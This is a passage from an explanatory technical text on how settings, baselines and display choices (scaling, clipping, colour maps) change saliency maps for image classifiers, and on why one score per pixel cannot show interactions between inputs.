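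Changing the patch size by one pixel, from 53 to 52 or 54, left the maps of the two standard networks almost the same, with an average SSIM of 0.92 and 0.96. But the localisation error for a single photograph varied with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points for GoogLeNet and 12 for ResNet-50. That is about a quarter of the average error, which the supplement to *SAM* gives as 35 and 46 per cent, though Bansal and colleagues describe it as about 10 per cent. Similar maps may score so differently because localisation measures usually apply a threshold to the map.

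Patch size is partly a meaningful choice, since losing a small spot and losing a large area are different changes to the image. But nobody has a reason to prefer 53 pixels to 52, so a conclusion that depends on that one-pixel difference has little value.

### Seeds, samples and stopping points

With 50 superpixels, LIME could grey out about $10^{15}$ different combinations. A typical run tries 500 or 1,000, and which ones it tries depends on the random seed. The seed would hardly matter if each superpixel added a fixed amount to the score regardless of which others were visible, because almost any large enough sample would then give the same coefficients.

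When inputs act together, LIME's result depends on which on-off cases it samples. For the function $\max(0, 2a + b - 1)$ from the first section, LIME gave (1.5, 0.5) with equal weights on all four cases. The fit gives (1, 1) if the sample misses the case where only $b$ is on, and (2, 0) if it misses the case where only $a$ is on.

Bansal and colleagues ran LIME with five random seeds and compared the later maps with the first. The average structural similarity (SSIM) was between 0.55 and 0.71, depending on the classifier. The number of superpixels seemed to matter far more, since changing it made the insertion scores vary 130.5 times as much as changing the seed did.

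That ratio is easy to misread, because it compares averages over all 1,735 photographs. A new seed raises the score on some photographs and lowers it on others, so most of its effect cancels out. On a single photograph, changing the seed moved the insertion score by a standard deviation of about 0.04. If these shifts are independent, the average over the whole collection moves by only

$$\frac{0.04}{\sqrt{1735}} \approx 0.001.$$

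The random seed has little effect on scores averaged over a large dataset, so someone comparing methods on that scale can mostly ignore it, but it still matters to a doctor with a single scan. Changing the number of superpixels presumably shifts the scores of many photographs in the same direction, so averaging doesn't remove its effect.

SmoothGrad has two settings, the number of noisy copies $n$ and the amount of noise $\sigma$, and more computing time removes the effect of only one of them. Take pixel values between −1 and 1 and the score

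$$f = \max(0, x_1) + 2\max(0, x_2), \qquad x_1 = 0.1,\ x_2 = -0.1.$$

The plain gradient is (1, 0). With enough samples, SmoothGrad gives (0.84, 0.32) for $\sigma = 0.1$ and (0.63, 0.74) for $\sigma = 0.3$. The larger $\sigma$ reverses the ranking of the two pixels because stronger noise lifts $x_2$ above zero more often. The number of samples affects only the precision. The 0.84 has a standard error of about 0.05 with 50 samples and 0.01 with 800.

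The usual default of 50 samples wasn't enough for the standard networks. When Bansal and colleagues used between 100 and 800 samples instead, the new maps had an average SSIM with the default map of 0.64 for GoogLeNet and 0.79 for ResNet-50. The average was at least 0.96 for the adversarially trained versions.

Smoothing can also make different classifiers look alike. The gradient maps of ResNet-50 and its adversarially trained counterpart had an average SSIM of 0.239. When Bansal and colleagues used guided backpropagation for ResNet-50 instead, the similarity to the other network's gradient rose to 0.377. SmoothGrad raised the similarity by up to 1.4 times as the number of samples grew. Bansal and colleagues warn that users could misjudge the classifier as a result. Some of the rise with SmoothGrad may be harmless, since SSIM is close to zero for noisy maps, as Binder and colleagues showed,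 and removing noise can reveal an existing similarity. The rise with guided backpropagation is harder to justify, because that method computes something else instead of estimating the gradient more precisely.

Methods that search for an explanation step by step also need a rule for when to stop. Meaningful perturbation, for example, learns which small part of an image to blur to lower the class score, and by default it stops at step 300. On a photograph of a studio couch, its map for ResNet-50 was stable at step 209, noisy at 289, stable again at 379 and noisy at 449.

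### The layer in Grad-CAM and the rule in LRP

Grad-CAM's main setting is the choice of layer. The last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 divides a 224-by-224-pixel photograph into a 7-by-7 grid, so each value in the map covers a square 32 pixels wide. An earlier layer has a finer grid, but it responds to simpler patterns, and averaging the gradient over positions can lose more information there. Böhle and colleagues cite a study of Alzheimer's scans in which the maps varied considerably with the layer's resolution.

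In *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, Cui and Fan (2026) argue that maps from different layers are all reasonable and reflect different stages of processing. This defence is fair if the reader knows which layer a map describes. But a value in a late layer also depends on pixels outside the square it covers in the enlarged map, so the map locates the evidence less precisely than it appears to.

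In LRP, the β-rule controls how much a map takes account of evidence against the class. Suppose a unit with a relevance of 2 receives inputs of 3, 1 and −2 from three lower units. The rule divides the relevance like this:

| β | Input 3 | Input 1 | Input −2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 0.75 | −1 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | −2 | 2 |

The total relevance stays the same, but a higher β introduces negative relevance. Further down the network, a pixel that feeds both the second and third of these units receives a share of the +1 and a share of the −2, which partly cancel. This can make a small diseased spot surrounded by healthy-looking tissue fade from the map.

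Böhle and colleagues tried values of β from 0 to 1 on their Alzheimer's network. The average maps kept a similar pattern but grew sparser as β rose. The ten most relevant brain regions also stayed fairly stable when ranked by total relevance or relevance per voxel, but were unstable when ranked by the ratio of a person's relevance to the average in healthy people. At high β, healthy people have very little relevance, and dividing by it probably inflates the ratios.

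The maps also became less closely related to a known sign of the disease, a shrunken hippocampus. Among correctly classified patients, the correlation between relevance in the hippocampus and its volume was:

| β | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | −0.560 | −0.562 | −0.525 | −0.457 | −0.361 |

The test set had scans from only 30 patients, so the figures are rough. Böhle and colleagues see them as support for values of β near 0. This argument concerns the maps' plausibility and doesn't establish whether they are faithful to the network. Someone who adjusts β until the map highlights the hippocampus can't then cite that highlighting as evidence that the network works properly.

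Their findings are milder than those of Bansal and colleagues, partly because they compared patterns in maps averaged over many people. An average can stay steady while individual maps change a lot, as happened with different LIME seeds.

### The baseline in integrated gradients

For a linear model that gives every pixel a weight of 2, integrated gradients assigns each pixel $2(x_i - x'_i)$, where $x_i$ is the pixel's value, $x'_i$ is its baseline value, black is 0 and white is 1.

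| Pixel | Black baseline | White baseline | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| Grey (0.5) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| White (1) | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The black pixel gets 0 with a black baseline and −2 with a white one. Both values are correct, because the pixel matches the black baseline and so changes nothing, but its darkness lowers the score by 2 compared with white.

As with the handwritten digits, a pixel with the same colour as the baseline always gets zero attribution on a straight path. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) illustrates this with an image of a killer whale, whose black parts don't show up in a map with a black baseline. It also gives the example of a medical model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. With a baseline of zero, a blood sugar level of zero gets no importance, even though it would be fatal.

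Researchers disagree about whether black is a sensible baseline. Cui and Fan defend it by analogy with speed, which people measure relative to things that stand still. They argue that people and models both understand images through pixel values, whose implicit reference is zero. Sarpong and Commey call a zero baseline "almost always wrong" for images and prefer a blurred or average image.

The argument for using zero as the baseline is weak, because coding black as 0 is only a convention. Clark and colleagues tested a reversed code in which 0 meant white. A black image also isn't neutral for a network. Cui and Fan show that an object detector still reports boxes and class scores for such an image, so they use that output as the reference.

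It is better to choose a baseline based on the comparison the user cares about. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) explains why a classifier finds a tumour on a microscope slide, and takes its baseline from slides without tumours. The map shows what sets this slide apart from tumour-free tissue. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) counts an explicit baseline as a possible advantage because it makes the question explicit. It also warns that an average state may be one that never occurs. Similarly, the average of thousands of photographs is a blur unlike any of them.

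*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) compares twelve baselines on two networks and finds that their effects on benchmark scores depend on the network, so the scores don't determine which baseline to use. On one measure, where higher is better, replacing a baseline of zeros with uniform random noise raised the score from 0.591 to 0.618 for EVA-02 but lowered it from 0.489 to 0.455 for ResNet101.

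### The path from the baseline to the image

Integrated gradients also needs a path from the baseline $x'$ to the image $x$. In *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, Kavak and Wachinger (2026) explain that the baseline determines the total to be attributed, $f(x) - f(x')$, while the path determines only how that total is divided among the pixels.

For example, let $f = x_1 x_2$, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an image of (1, 1). The straight path raises both pixels together and attributes 1/2 to each. If $x_1$ rises first, the score stays at 0 until $x_2$ starts to rise, so $x_2$ gets the full attribution of 1. If $x_2$ rises first, $x_1$ gets it all. If each pixel contributed separately, as in $f = x_1 + x_2$, every path would give the same map.

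Several methods replace the straight path to try to reduce noise in the maps. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, 2021) reveals the least important pixels first. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) break the difference between baseline and image into components and add the dominant shapes before the fine detail. They report cleaner maps and better scores, but note that the mathematics behind the path doesn't guarantee faithfulness. Their path also adds a setting that controls how far the components overlap. At its maximum of 1, the path becomes the usual straight line, and they use 0.4.

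Methods that need more computation use image generators, networks that turn random noise into pictures, to plot a curved path from noise to the photograph. Kavak and Wachinger suspected that starting from noise helped but that curving the path didn't, and they tested this on three image collections and two classifiers. The table shows average results for the removal tests.

| Baseline and path | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
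|---|---|---|
| Black, straight | 0.264 | 0.277 |
| Noise, curved by a diffusion generator | 0.156 | 0.320 |
| Noise, curved by a flow-matching generator | 0.136 | 0.335 |
| One random noise image, straight | 0.127 | 0.347 |
| One random noise image, average of 16 varied paths | 0.099 | 0.417 |
| Average of 16 random noise images, straight | 0.090 | 0.458 |

A straight line from random noise did at least as well on average as the generators' curved paths, and averaging over 16 noise baselines did best. Kavak and Wachinger also tested the curves more directly by keeping the generators' start and end points and straightening the path between them, and found no consistent benefit from the curves. For the diffusion generator, straightening improved the result in 33 of 48 comparisons and worsened it in 3. For the flow-matching generator, it improved the result in 10 and worsened it in 13, with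 no clear difference in the rest.

The tests may partly explain the large gap between the black and noise baselines. They replace removed pixels with the average colour of the training images, which is close to mid-grey, as is the average of the noise baselines. A map with a black baseline gives dark pixels almost no attribution, even though the tests change those pixels by turning them grey. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* reports a similar match: a blurred baseline did particularly well when the test removed pixels by blurring them.

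The tests can't account for the whole gap, though. Averaging over noise baselines also raised the pointing-game score, which is measured without removing pixels, from 0.71 to 0.85. Averaging made the maps for different classes of the same image less alike, too.

### Small changes to the image

A map can also change when the settings stay the same and the image changes slightly. The gradient of a ReLU network jumps where one linear piece meets the next. Take

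$$f = \max(3x_1 + x_2,\ x_1 + 3x_2).$$

The score is 4.03 at both (1.01, 1.00) and (1.00, 1.01), but the gradient changes from (3, 1) to (1, 3). Integrated gradients with a black baseline also changes abruptly, from (3.03, 1.00) to (1.00, 3.03). Shapley values change only slightly, from (2.03, 2.00) to (2.00, 2.03).

Sarpong and Commey summarise work in which researchers deliberately constructed, for real networks, nearly invisible alterations that left the prediction almost the same but changed the map substantially. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, point out that earlier studies of this problem mostly examined gradient methods.

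This differs from sensitivity to a random seed, because the correct map may have changed too. Both gradients in the example are exact, so the jump is a property of the function, and a method that removed it would give the wrong local sensitivity.

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, argue that the usual robustness tests count the network's faults against attribution methods. In one example, they added uniform noise of up to 0.05 to each pixel, and the network misclassified about half of the noisy copies. With noise of up to 0.06, it misclassified 85 per cent. The copies still looked like the original, but there was little reason to expect the same map when the network classified them differently.

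One proposed measure compares only images that the network treats alike. For each image, a small generator learns to produce variants that look similar and that the network assigns to the same class with a similar score. The measure is how much the map changes on average across these variants. It was tested on handwritten digits, small photographs and chest X-rays, each with a well-trained and a poorly trained network. It ranked the attribution methods in the same order for both networks, whereas the order changed under older measures.

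However, a classifier can give two images similar scores for different reasons. The two images in the example above have the same score but opposite gradients, so this measure would still penalize the gradient for a jump that comes from the function itself.

Steadiness alone doesn't make a method good, since a method that produced the same map for every image would be perfectly steady. In these experiments, SmoothGrad was the second steadiest method but came last on fidelity, which measures how well the attributions of removed pixels predict the drop in the classifier's score.

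### What users can do about it

More samples or steps reduce the random part of the variation. Google Cloud's guide *Limitations of Vertex Explainable AI* warns that attributions "could change dramatically" when users increase the number of steps. Integrated gradients has a built-in check, completeness. For the saturating function $1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$ at $x = 2$, three gradients taken at 2/3, 4/3 and 2 give an attribution of 2/3 instead of 1, and the gap shows that three steps are too few. LIME and SmoothGrad have no equivalent check for sampling error, but running them again with another seed shows how much of the map is due to chance.

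The choice of a single baseline is arbitrary, so a common remedy is to average over several, and *FRInGe* (2026) lists several versions of this. Google Cloud suggests using a black and a white image together. In the linear example, this gives the same map as a single grey baseline. The black pixel now gets −1, but the grey pixel gets 0, so the map now leaves out grey instead of black. When two baselines give opposite signs, the reader learns more from seeing both maps than from seeing their average.

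Averaging over baselines drawn from random noise or training images makes the map depend less on one colour. The user still has to choose the distribution, and *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* raises the question of whether this only postpones the problem, which to a large extent it does. But the user can choose a distribution that fits a real question, such as scans of healthy people to show how a patient's scan differs from theirs. Averaging also takes more computing time because the result needs more samples to settle.

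Methods with few settings, such as the plain gradient, are easier to reproduce and leave less room for choosing a flattering map. But they still involve assumptions, which users accept without having to state them. The plain gradient is SmoothGrad with the noise set to zero, and for a linear model, gradient times input is integrated gradients with a black baseline.

Adversarial training makes some maps less sensitive to these settings. Across the settings that Bansal and colleagues tested, the maps' localisation, deletion and insertion scores varied 2.4 times less for adversarially trained networks than for standard ones. The maps were clearly steadier for gradient methods, but not consistently for occlusion or LIME. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the training protects against small changes in pixels but not against covering whole areas. The adversarially trained networks were also less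 accurate, classifying 51 and 56 per cent of ImageNet's validation images correctly, against 69 and 76 per cent for the standard ones. And because adversarial training produces a new classifier, it can't steady the maps of one that a hospital already uses.

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attribution maps. It covers the model, the score to be explained, the baseline, how pixels are removed, the path, the numbers of steps and samples, the seeds, and how the map is processed for display. It also asks for a sanity check and for measures of faithfulness and stability. Their sample entry for integrated gradients specifies 200 steps and a baseline blurred with a radius of 30 pixels, with an error below 1 per cent compared with 2,000 steps. They consider dependence on the baseline a failure only if researchers don't state which baseline they used or if they present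 the result as the only correct map.

A list of the method's settings lets others reproduce a map and see which comparison it is based on. It doesn't stop someone from trying twenty settings and reporting the one that gives the most convincing picture. Researchers could prevent this by fixing the meaningful settings, such as the baseline, before looking at any maps, and by showing how the result varies over a reasonable range of the arbitrary ones. If a bright spot appears with only one seed or patch size, they shouldn't base an argument on it.

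## How scaling and colour change what a reader sees

Even when a method's settings and scores are fixed, the picture a reader sees depends on how software displays those scores. The software combines the scores for each pixel's colour channels, keeps or drops their signs, rescales them, cuts off extreme values and assigns colours. None of these steps involves the classifier, but Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), who introduced the SmoothGrad method, found that they can greatly affect the impression a map gives.

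### Merging the colour channels

Many methods give a colour pixel three scores, one each for red, green and blue, but a heatmap shows only one number per pixel. The table shows four ways to merge a pixel's three scores into one, using two pixels as examples.

| Rule | Pixel A: (+0.6, −0.5, 0) | Pixel B: (+0.2, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Sum of absolute values | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| Largest value | 0.6 | 0.2 |
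| Root mean square | 0.45 | 0.12 |

Pixel A ranks below B when the channels are summed and above it under the other rules. If the scores are contributions, the sum is the right number, because the 0.6 that A added to the class score through its red channel is mostly offset by the 0.5 it took away through its green one. If the scores are sensitivities, the sum measures how the class score changes when all three channels brighten equally. At A that change is small, but the class score changes strongly if A turns redder and less green, and the sum does not show this.

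Captum, Meta's library of attribution methods, adds up the channels before taking the absolute value, so A gets 0.1. According to *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (2019), SmoothGrad's own code takes the absolute values first, so A gets 1.1. A caption could accurately say "absolute values" for either calculation.

In *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024) compared merging rules on photographs of barley grains, using networks that detect a fungal infection or a damaged husk. No rule was best for all attribution methods. The choice of rule had little effect on how well one version of LRP matched hand-drawn annotations, but it mattered for the plain gradient and guided backpropagation. They advise choosing a rule for its meaning, then looking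 for a method that performs well with it.

### Keeping or dropping the signs

Two pixels with scores of +0.8 and −0.8 look equally important under Captum's default, which shows absolute values. Google Cloud's default, described in *Configure feature-based visualization settings*, shows only positive scores, so the negative pixel disappears. A signed display gives them opposite colours.

Smilkov and colleagues found that whether to show gradients with their signs or as absolute values depends on the images. MNIST's digits are always white, so a positive gradient is evidence for the class. In photographs, a white ball on a dark background may have positive gradients and a dark ball on a bright background negative ones, although both are evidence for "ball". For photographs, they got clearer maps by using absolute values.

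For contributions, dropping the signs is riskier, because it makes evidence against a class look like evidence for it. Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions*, describe two common patterns of negative scores. Some lie beside positive scores, probably on the other side of an edge the network detects, and add little except clutter. Others cover a whole feature that counts against the class. They recommend showing experts both signs at first and hiding the negative scores only if most are redundant.

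### Normalising the scores

Raw scores can be any size, but a colour map covers a fixed range, usually from 0 to 1. The simplest way to fit the scores into that range is to divide each one by the largest score in the image. Suppose three pixels in one image have scores of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.010, and three in another have scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 1.0. After the division, both sets become 0.1, 0.2 and 1, so their heatmaps are identical even though every score in the second image is 100 times larger.

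A colour bar doesn't necessarily reveal this. Captum leaves it out by default. When users turn it on for such a map, it runs from 0 to 1 whatever the raw scores were, because Captum draws it from the normalised values. Captum warns users when the number it divides by is below 0.00001, but the number for the weaker image in this example is far above that limit.

Another common formula stretches each map from its minimum to its maximum:

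$$A_i' = \frac{A_i - \min A}{\max A - \min A}.$$

Stretching a map's scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1 moves the zero point if some scores are negative. Scores of −1, 0 and 3, for example, become 0, 0.25 and 1. Zennit's *Visualizing Results*, the guide to a library for LRP, describes this stretching as the default, along with a colour map that runs from blue at 0 through white at 0.5 to red at 1. A pixel with an original score of zero therefore looks pale blue, as if it counted slightly against the class, while a pixel with a score of +1 would look neutral. The library's symmetric option prevents this. It would stretch the example from −3 to 3, which puts zero back at white.

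The same formula can make irrelevant pixels look moderately important when the colour map runs from dark to bright. *Deep interpretable architecture for plant diseases classification* (2019) applied it to the scores from several methods and plotted the results. The values from two versions of LRP clustered around 0.5, probably because most raw scores were close to zero and the largest positive and negative scores were about equal in magnitude. The values from Grad-CAM and the plain gradient clustered near 0.

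### Clipping the extremes

A few pixels often have far higher scores than the rest. Smilkov and colleagues found that dividing every score by the maximum then leaves the map almost entirely black. They recommend clipping scores at the 99th percentile, which gives the top 1 per cent of pixels the same colour and spreads the remaining colours over the others.

Sundararajan and colleagues measured how much of the attribution a linear display makes visible, using integrated gradients on a photograph of a fireboat. The display showed roughly the 500 strongest pixels, which held only 7.7 per cent of the total attribution. To cover 75 per cent, it would have to include pixels about 25 times weaker than the strongest one. If the strongest pixel has a brightness of 255, these weaker pixels have a brightness of about 10, which looks black. Clipping the scores at the 99th percentile reduced the ratio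 to 5 and raised their brightness to about 50, which is visible. It also made all the pixels above that percentile look the same, although their scores differ by up to a factor of five.

Clipping an attribution map can affect whether a reader notices a feature. On a retinal scan from a patient with diabetic eye disease, the unclipped map left out many of the small haemorrhages that the clipped one showed. The clipped map also highlighted a notch in the image, which isn't a sign of the disease but may be a clue about the camera. However, clipping also brings up irrelevant features, and eye doctors who compared the two kinds of map preferred the unclipped one about two to one.

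"Clipping 2 per cent" can refer to a share of the pixels or a share of the total attribution. Smilkov and colleagues count pixels, whereas Captum by default clips the strongest pixels that together hold 2 per cent of the total attribution. Suppose 5 pixels in an image have a score of 100 and the other 995 have a score of 1. Clipping the top 2 per cent of pixels lowers the limit to 1, so every pixel gets the brightest colour. The total attribution is 1,495, and a single strong pixel holds more than 2 per cent of it, so Captum's limit stays at 100 and its map shows five bright dots on an almost blank background.

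The difference is also large on real maps. The 500 strongest pixels of the fireboat map hold 7.7 per cent of the attribution, so Captum's rule would clip at most about 130 pixels, whereas clipping at the 99th percentile of a million pixels affects about 10,000.

Many displays also hide the weakest scores. Google Cloud's sample settings for integrated gradients leave out everything below the 70th percentile and above the 99.9th. Hiding scores below each map's own 70th percentile gives a clean background but leaves about 30 per cent of the pixels visible on any image. Because the setting determines the size of the highlighted area, that size can't show whether the network relied on a small spot or on the whole picture.

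### Logarithms and enlargement

A curve can make weak scores visible without cutting off the strong ones. Oliveira, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking the Influence of Pre-training on Explanation Performance in MR Image Classification*, took absolute values and displayed each score $s$ as

$$-\frac{\log\big(1 - s\,(1 - 1/b)\big)}{\log b}, \qquad b = 0.5.$$

With this $b$ the formula simplifies to $\log_2(1 + s)$, so 0 and 1 stay the same, 0.1 becomes 0.14 and 0.5 becomes 0.58. The effect is mild, but $b = 0.01$ would raise 0.1 to 0.52, so a pixel with a tenth of the top score would appear about half as bright as the top pixel. The order of the pixels stays the same for any such $b$, so a reader can still tell which of two pixels scored higher, but can't judge by how much without knowing the curve.

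Programs also have to enlarge Grad-CAM's coarse maps. A 224-by-224 heatmap made from a 7-by-7 grid has 50,176 coloured pixels, all derived from 49 scores. MONAI, a medical imaging library, has a function for class activation maps, the forerunner of Grad-CAM, that enlarges and normalises the maps by default.

Some attribution methods compute scores on a coarse grid and interpolate the remaining pixel values. For example, a row of three grid cells, each 32 pixels wide, might have scores of 0, 1 and 0. Copying each score across its cell produces a block 32 pixels wide with hard edges. Interpolating linearly between the cell centres produces a peak 64 pixels wide that fades gradually on both sides. The interpolated version looks more detailed, but the shading between the centres adds no information about the network. Showing the grid cells would make the real resolution obvious.

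### Colours and overlays

The same colour can mean different things in attribution maps from different tools. Captum's default for signed scores uses red for negative and green for positive, which is hard to read for people with red-green colour blindness. Zennit's default uses red for positive and blue for negative. Google Cloud uses pink for negative and green for positive scores with integrated gradients. For its region-based method XRAI, it uses a scale from blue to yellow, on which blue means only "least influential".

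Laying the map over the photograph shows where the scores belong, but it also mixes the colours of the two images. Captum's overlay draws the heatmap at 50 per cent opacity over a greyscale copy of the photograph, so each pixel's colour is the average of the two. Two pixels with the same score therefore look different if one lies on dark fur and the other on snow. Another Captum display mode multiplies the photograph by the normalised scores, so a black ball stays black even if it has the highest scores in the image.

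Drawing the photograph in grey keeps readers from confusing its colours with the map's. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* does this for microscope images of tissue, where the stain is coloured. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest drawing only the outlines of the most important regions, which leaves the image visible. Their procedure first fills small holes in the map and removes isolated specks, which they admit can misrepresent a network that relies on a noise-like texture. Outlines also hide differences in score within a region. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024) treats masks, contour lines and heatmaps as three levels of detail for the same scores.

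### One scale for all maps or one for each

Any comparison of brightness between maps needs a shared scale. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, makes the same point about comparing maps across images. One way to set the scale is to collect the scores from all the maps, choose a low percentile $P_{\text{low}}$ and a high one $P_{\text{high}}$, and display each score $u$ as

$$\frac{u - P_{\text{low}}}{P_{\text{high}} - P_{\text{low}}},$$

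with values below 0 set to 0 and values above 1 set to 1. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) uses this formula to decide how much of each image region to reveal. Tětková and colleagues divide by the 99th percentile of all the maps from one method, because a single outlier could distort a scale based on the maximum.

Böhle and colleagues coloured their average maps of brain scans on a shared scale, using percentiles from the Alzheimer's patients' average map. Voxels below that map's 50th percentile are black, and the colours then run through red and yellow up to the 99.5th percentile, above which voxels are white. Because the healthy group's maps use the same limits, readers can see from the LRP maps that healthy people had much less relevance. If each map had its own scale, the healthy group's strongest voxels would be as bright as the patients'.

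In the same paper's maps of two individual patients, the colour scale starts at the 90th percentile of the average patient map, and lower scores are transparent. A voxel scoring at the 80th percentile would therefore be coloured in the average maps but invisible in the individual ones. A reader comparing the two figures could easily conclude that the individual maps are more sharply focused than they are.

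The attribution maps for a video's frames need a shared scale, because with a separate scale for each frame, a frame that barely mattered would look as important as the decisive one. *Expresso-AI* (2026), which explains networks that diagnose depression from video, scales the scores over a whole clip.

Separate scales can also mislead when a figure compares two classes. Suppose two pixels have scores of 1.0 and 0.5 for "dog", and 0.01 and 0.02 for "cat". Both pixels score higher for "dog". After each map is divided by its own maximum, the scores are 1 and 0.5 for "dog", and 0.5 and 1 for "cat", so the second pixel now appears to support "cat" more. Smilkov and colleagues scaled the maps for two classes separately to the range from 0 to 1 before subtracting one from the other. This can show whether the maps peak in different places, which was their aim, but a pixel's colour in the result doesn't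 reliably show which class it supports.

Comparing attribution maps from two models requires a shared colour scale, but that may not be enough. If one network's class scores are twice another's, both choose the same class for every image, yet every gradient and every contribution is twice as large in the first. The attribution values first need a common unit. One can, for instance, explain probabilities in both networks or divide each contribution by the total. Different attribution methods often have no common unit, because a sensitivity and a contribution measure different things. Böhle and colleagues therefore set separate scales for LRP and guided backpropagation, so readers can compare patients with healthy people within each method but cannot compare brightness between the methods.

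Scaling each image separately is reasonable when the only question is where its strongest scores lie. A shared scale could hide them. If the two images with maxima of 0.010 and 1.0 share a scale, the weaker one is almost black, and a reader can't see that its third pixel scored ten times as much as its first. Printing the maximum next to each separately scaled map, or showing both versions, lets a reader compare scores within and between images.

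### What a figure should report

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend labelling each map with the class it explains, the classifier's score for that class, and whether the colours distinguish positive from negative scores. Readers also need to know how the program merged the channels, what raw scores the ends of the colour scale stand for, and whether all the maps share that scale. A sufficient caption might read:

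> This map shows integrated gradients with a black baseline for the class "dog" (score 7.2). It sums the channels and shows only positive scores. Colours run linearly from 0 to 0.04, the 99th percentile of the six maps in this figure, and higher scores share the top colour. The map is overlaid at 50 per cent opacity on a greyscale photograph.

Readers need to know how a map was scaled and coloured even when a paper names the software, because defaults differ between tools and can change between versions. For example, the toolkit documented in caiivs calls Captum's drawing function but by default shows signed scores over the photograph with a colour bar, whereas Captum's own defaults show absolute values without either. Publishing the raw scores with the picture lets readers redraw the map on another scale and check whether a bright spot is still there.

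## Why one score per pixel cannot show interactions

Even with well-chosen settings and a clear colour scale, an attribution map gives only one number per pixel. That is enough if each pixel contributes to the class score independently, but it can't show how pixels affect the score in combination.

### What an interaction is

As before, let $v(S)$ be the class score when only the inputs in the set $S$ are present and the baseline fills in for the rest. The interaction of two inputs $a$ and $b$ is

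$$v(\{a,b\}) - v(\{a\}) - v(\{b\}) + v(\varnothing),$$

which is the effect of adding both minus the effects of adding each one alone. In the small network $\max(0, 2a + b - 1)$ from the first section, $a$ alone produces 1, $b$ alone produces 0 and both together produce 2, so the interaction is 1. A positive interaction means that the inputs achieve more together than separately. A negative one means that they achieve less, for instance because they carry the same evidence.

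Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, use a general form for any set of inputs:

$$m(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S| - |T|}\, v(T).$$

For a single input, $m$ is its effect when added to the baseline. For a pair, it is the interaction above. For three inputs, it is what remains after subtracting the effects of the single inputs and the pairs. The class score is the baseline score plus all these terms. Ten inputs have 1,023 of them, but a map of ten inputs has only ten numbers, so an attribution method must either leave out the joint terms or assign them to individual inputs. Shapley values divide each term equally among its members, while occluding one input at a time gives the whole term to every member:

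$$A_i^{\text{Shapley}} = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{m(S)}{|S|}, \qquad A_i^{\text{occlusion}} = \sum_{S \ni i} m(S).$$

In both cases the map contains only the totals, and many different sets of terms have the same totals.

### Four rules and their maps

The following four rules each take two inputs that can be 0 or 1. AND gives 1 if both inputs are 1, OR gives 1 if at least one is 1, XOR gives 1 if exactly one is 1, and the fourth rule gives the average of the two inputs. The output to be explained is the one at (1, 1), and the baseline is (0, 0), where all four rules give 0.

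| Rule | Only $a$ on | Only $b$ on | Both on | Interaction | Shapley values | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| XOR | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0, 0 | −1, −1 |

When two inputs are both on, Shapley values give the same map for their AND, their OR and their average. But switching off one input lowers the output from 1 to 0 for AND, leaves it at 1 for OR and halves it for the average. Someone who has only the map can't tell which of these would happen.

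Any method that satisfies completeness and treats the two inputs alike must give each of them 0.5, because the inputs are interchangeable in every rule and their attributions must add up to the output of 1. Integrated gradients, for example, gives (0.5, 0.5) for the first three rules if one writes them as $ab$, $a + b - ab$ and $(a + b)/2$.

By the same argument, both inputs to XOR get a score of zero. Each input adds 1 to the output if it is switched on first and subtracts 1 if it is switched on second, so the effects cancel out. The map looks as if the function ignored both inputs, although switching off either one would change the output from 0 to 1.

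Occlusion gives a different result for each of the four rules in this example. For OR, however, it scores both inputs zero, as if neither mattered. The same problem arose with the dog's two ears in the deletion example. The heatmap may also hide the differences that occlusion finds. If software takes absolute values and divides each map by its largest value, the maps for AND, the average and XOR all become (1, 1).

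An interaction also depends on what "absent" means. If the baseline for AND is (1, 0) instead of (0, 0), input $a$ already has its baseline value, so $b$ gets the full attribution of 1 and the interaction disappears. Sarpong and Commey say the definition of $v$ is often the most consequential choice in methods based on Shapley values. Enouen and Liu fill in absent inputs with values that usually occur with the present ones, which can create an interaction even in an additive model. Suppose two pixels always share the same brightness $x$, which averages zero over the dataset, and the model computes their mean. Either pixel alone determines the output $x$, so the redundancy in the data produces an interaction of $x - x - x + 0 = -x$. With a fixed baseline of zero, each pixel contributes $x/2$ and there is no interaction.

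*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) also notes that individual Shapley values can't reveal synergies or redundancies. Scores for pairs of inputs would supply the missing number in these examples, but *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) proves that pair scores can be zero or misleading for an XOR of three inputs.

### A region that matters only with another

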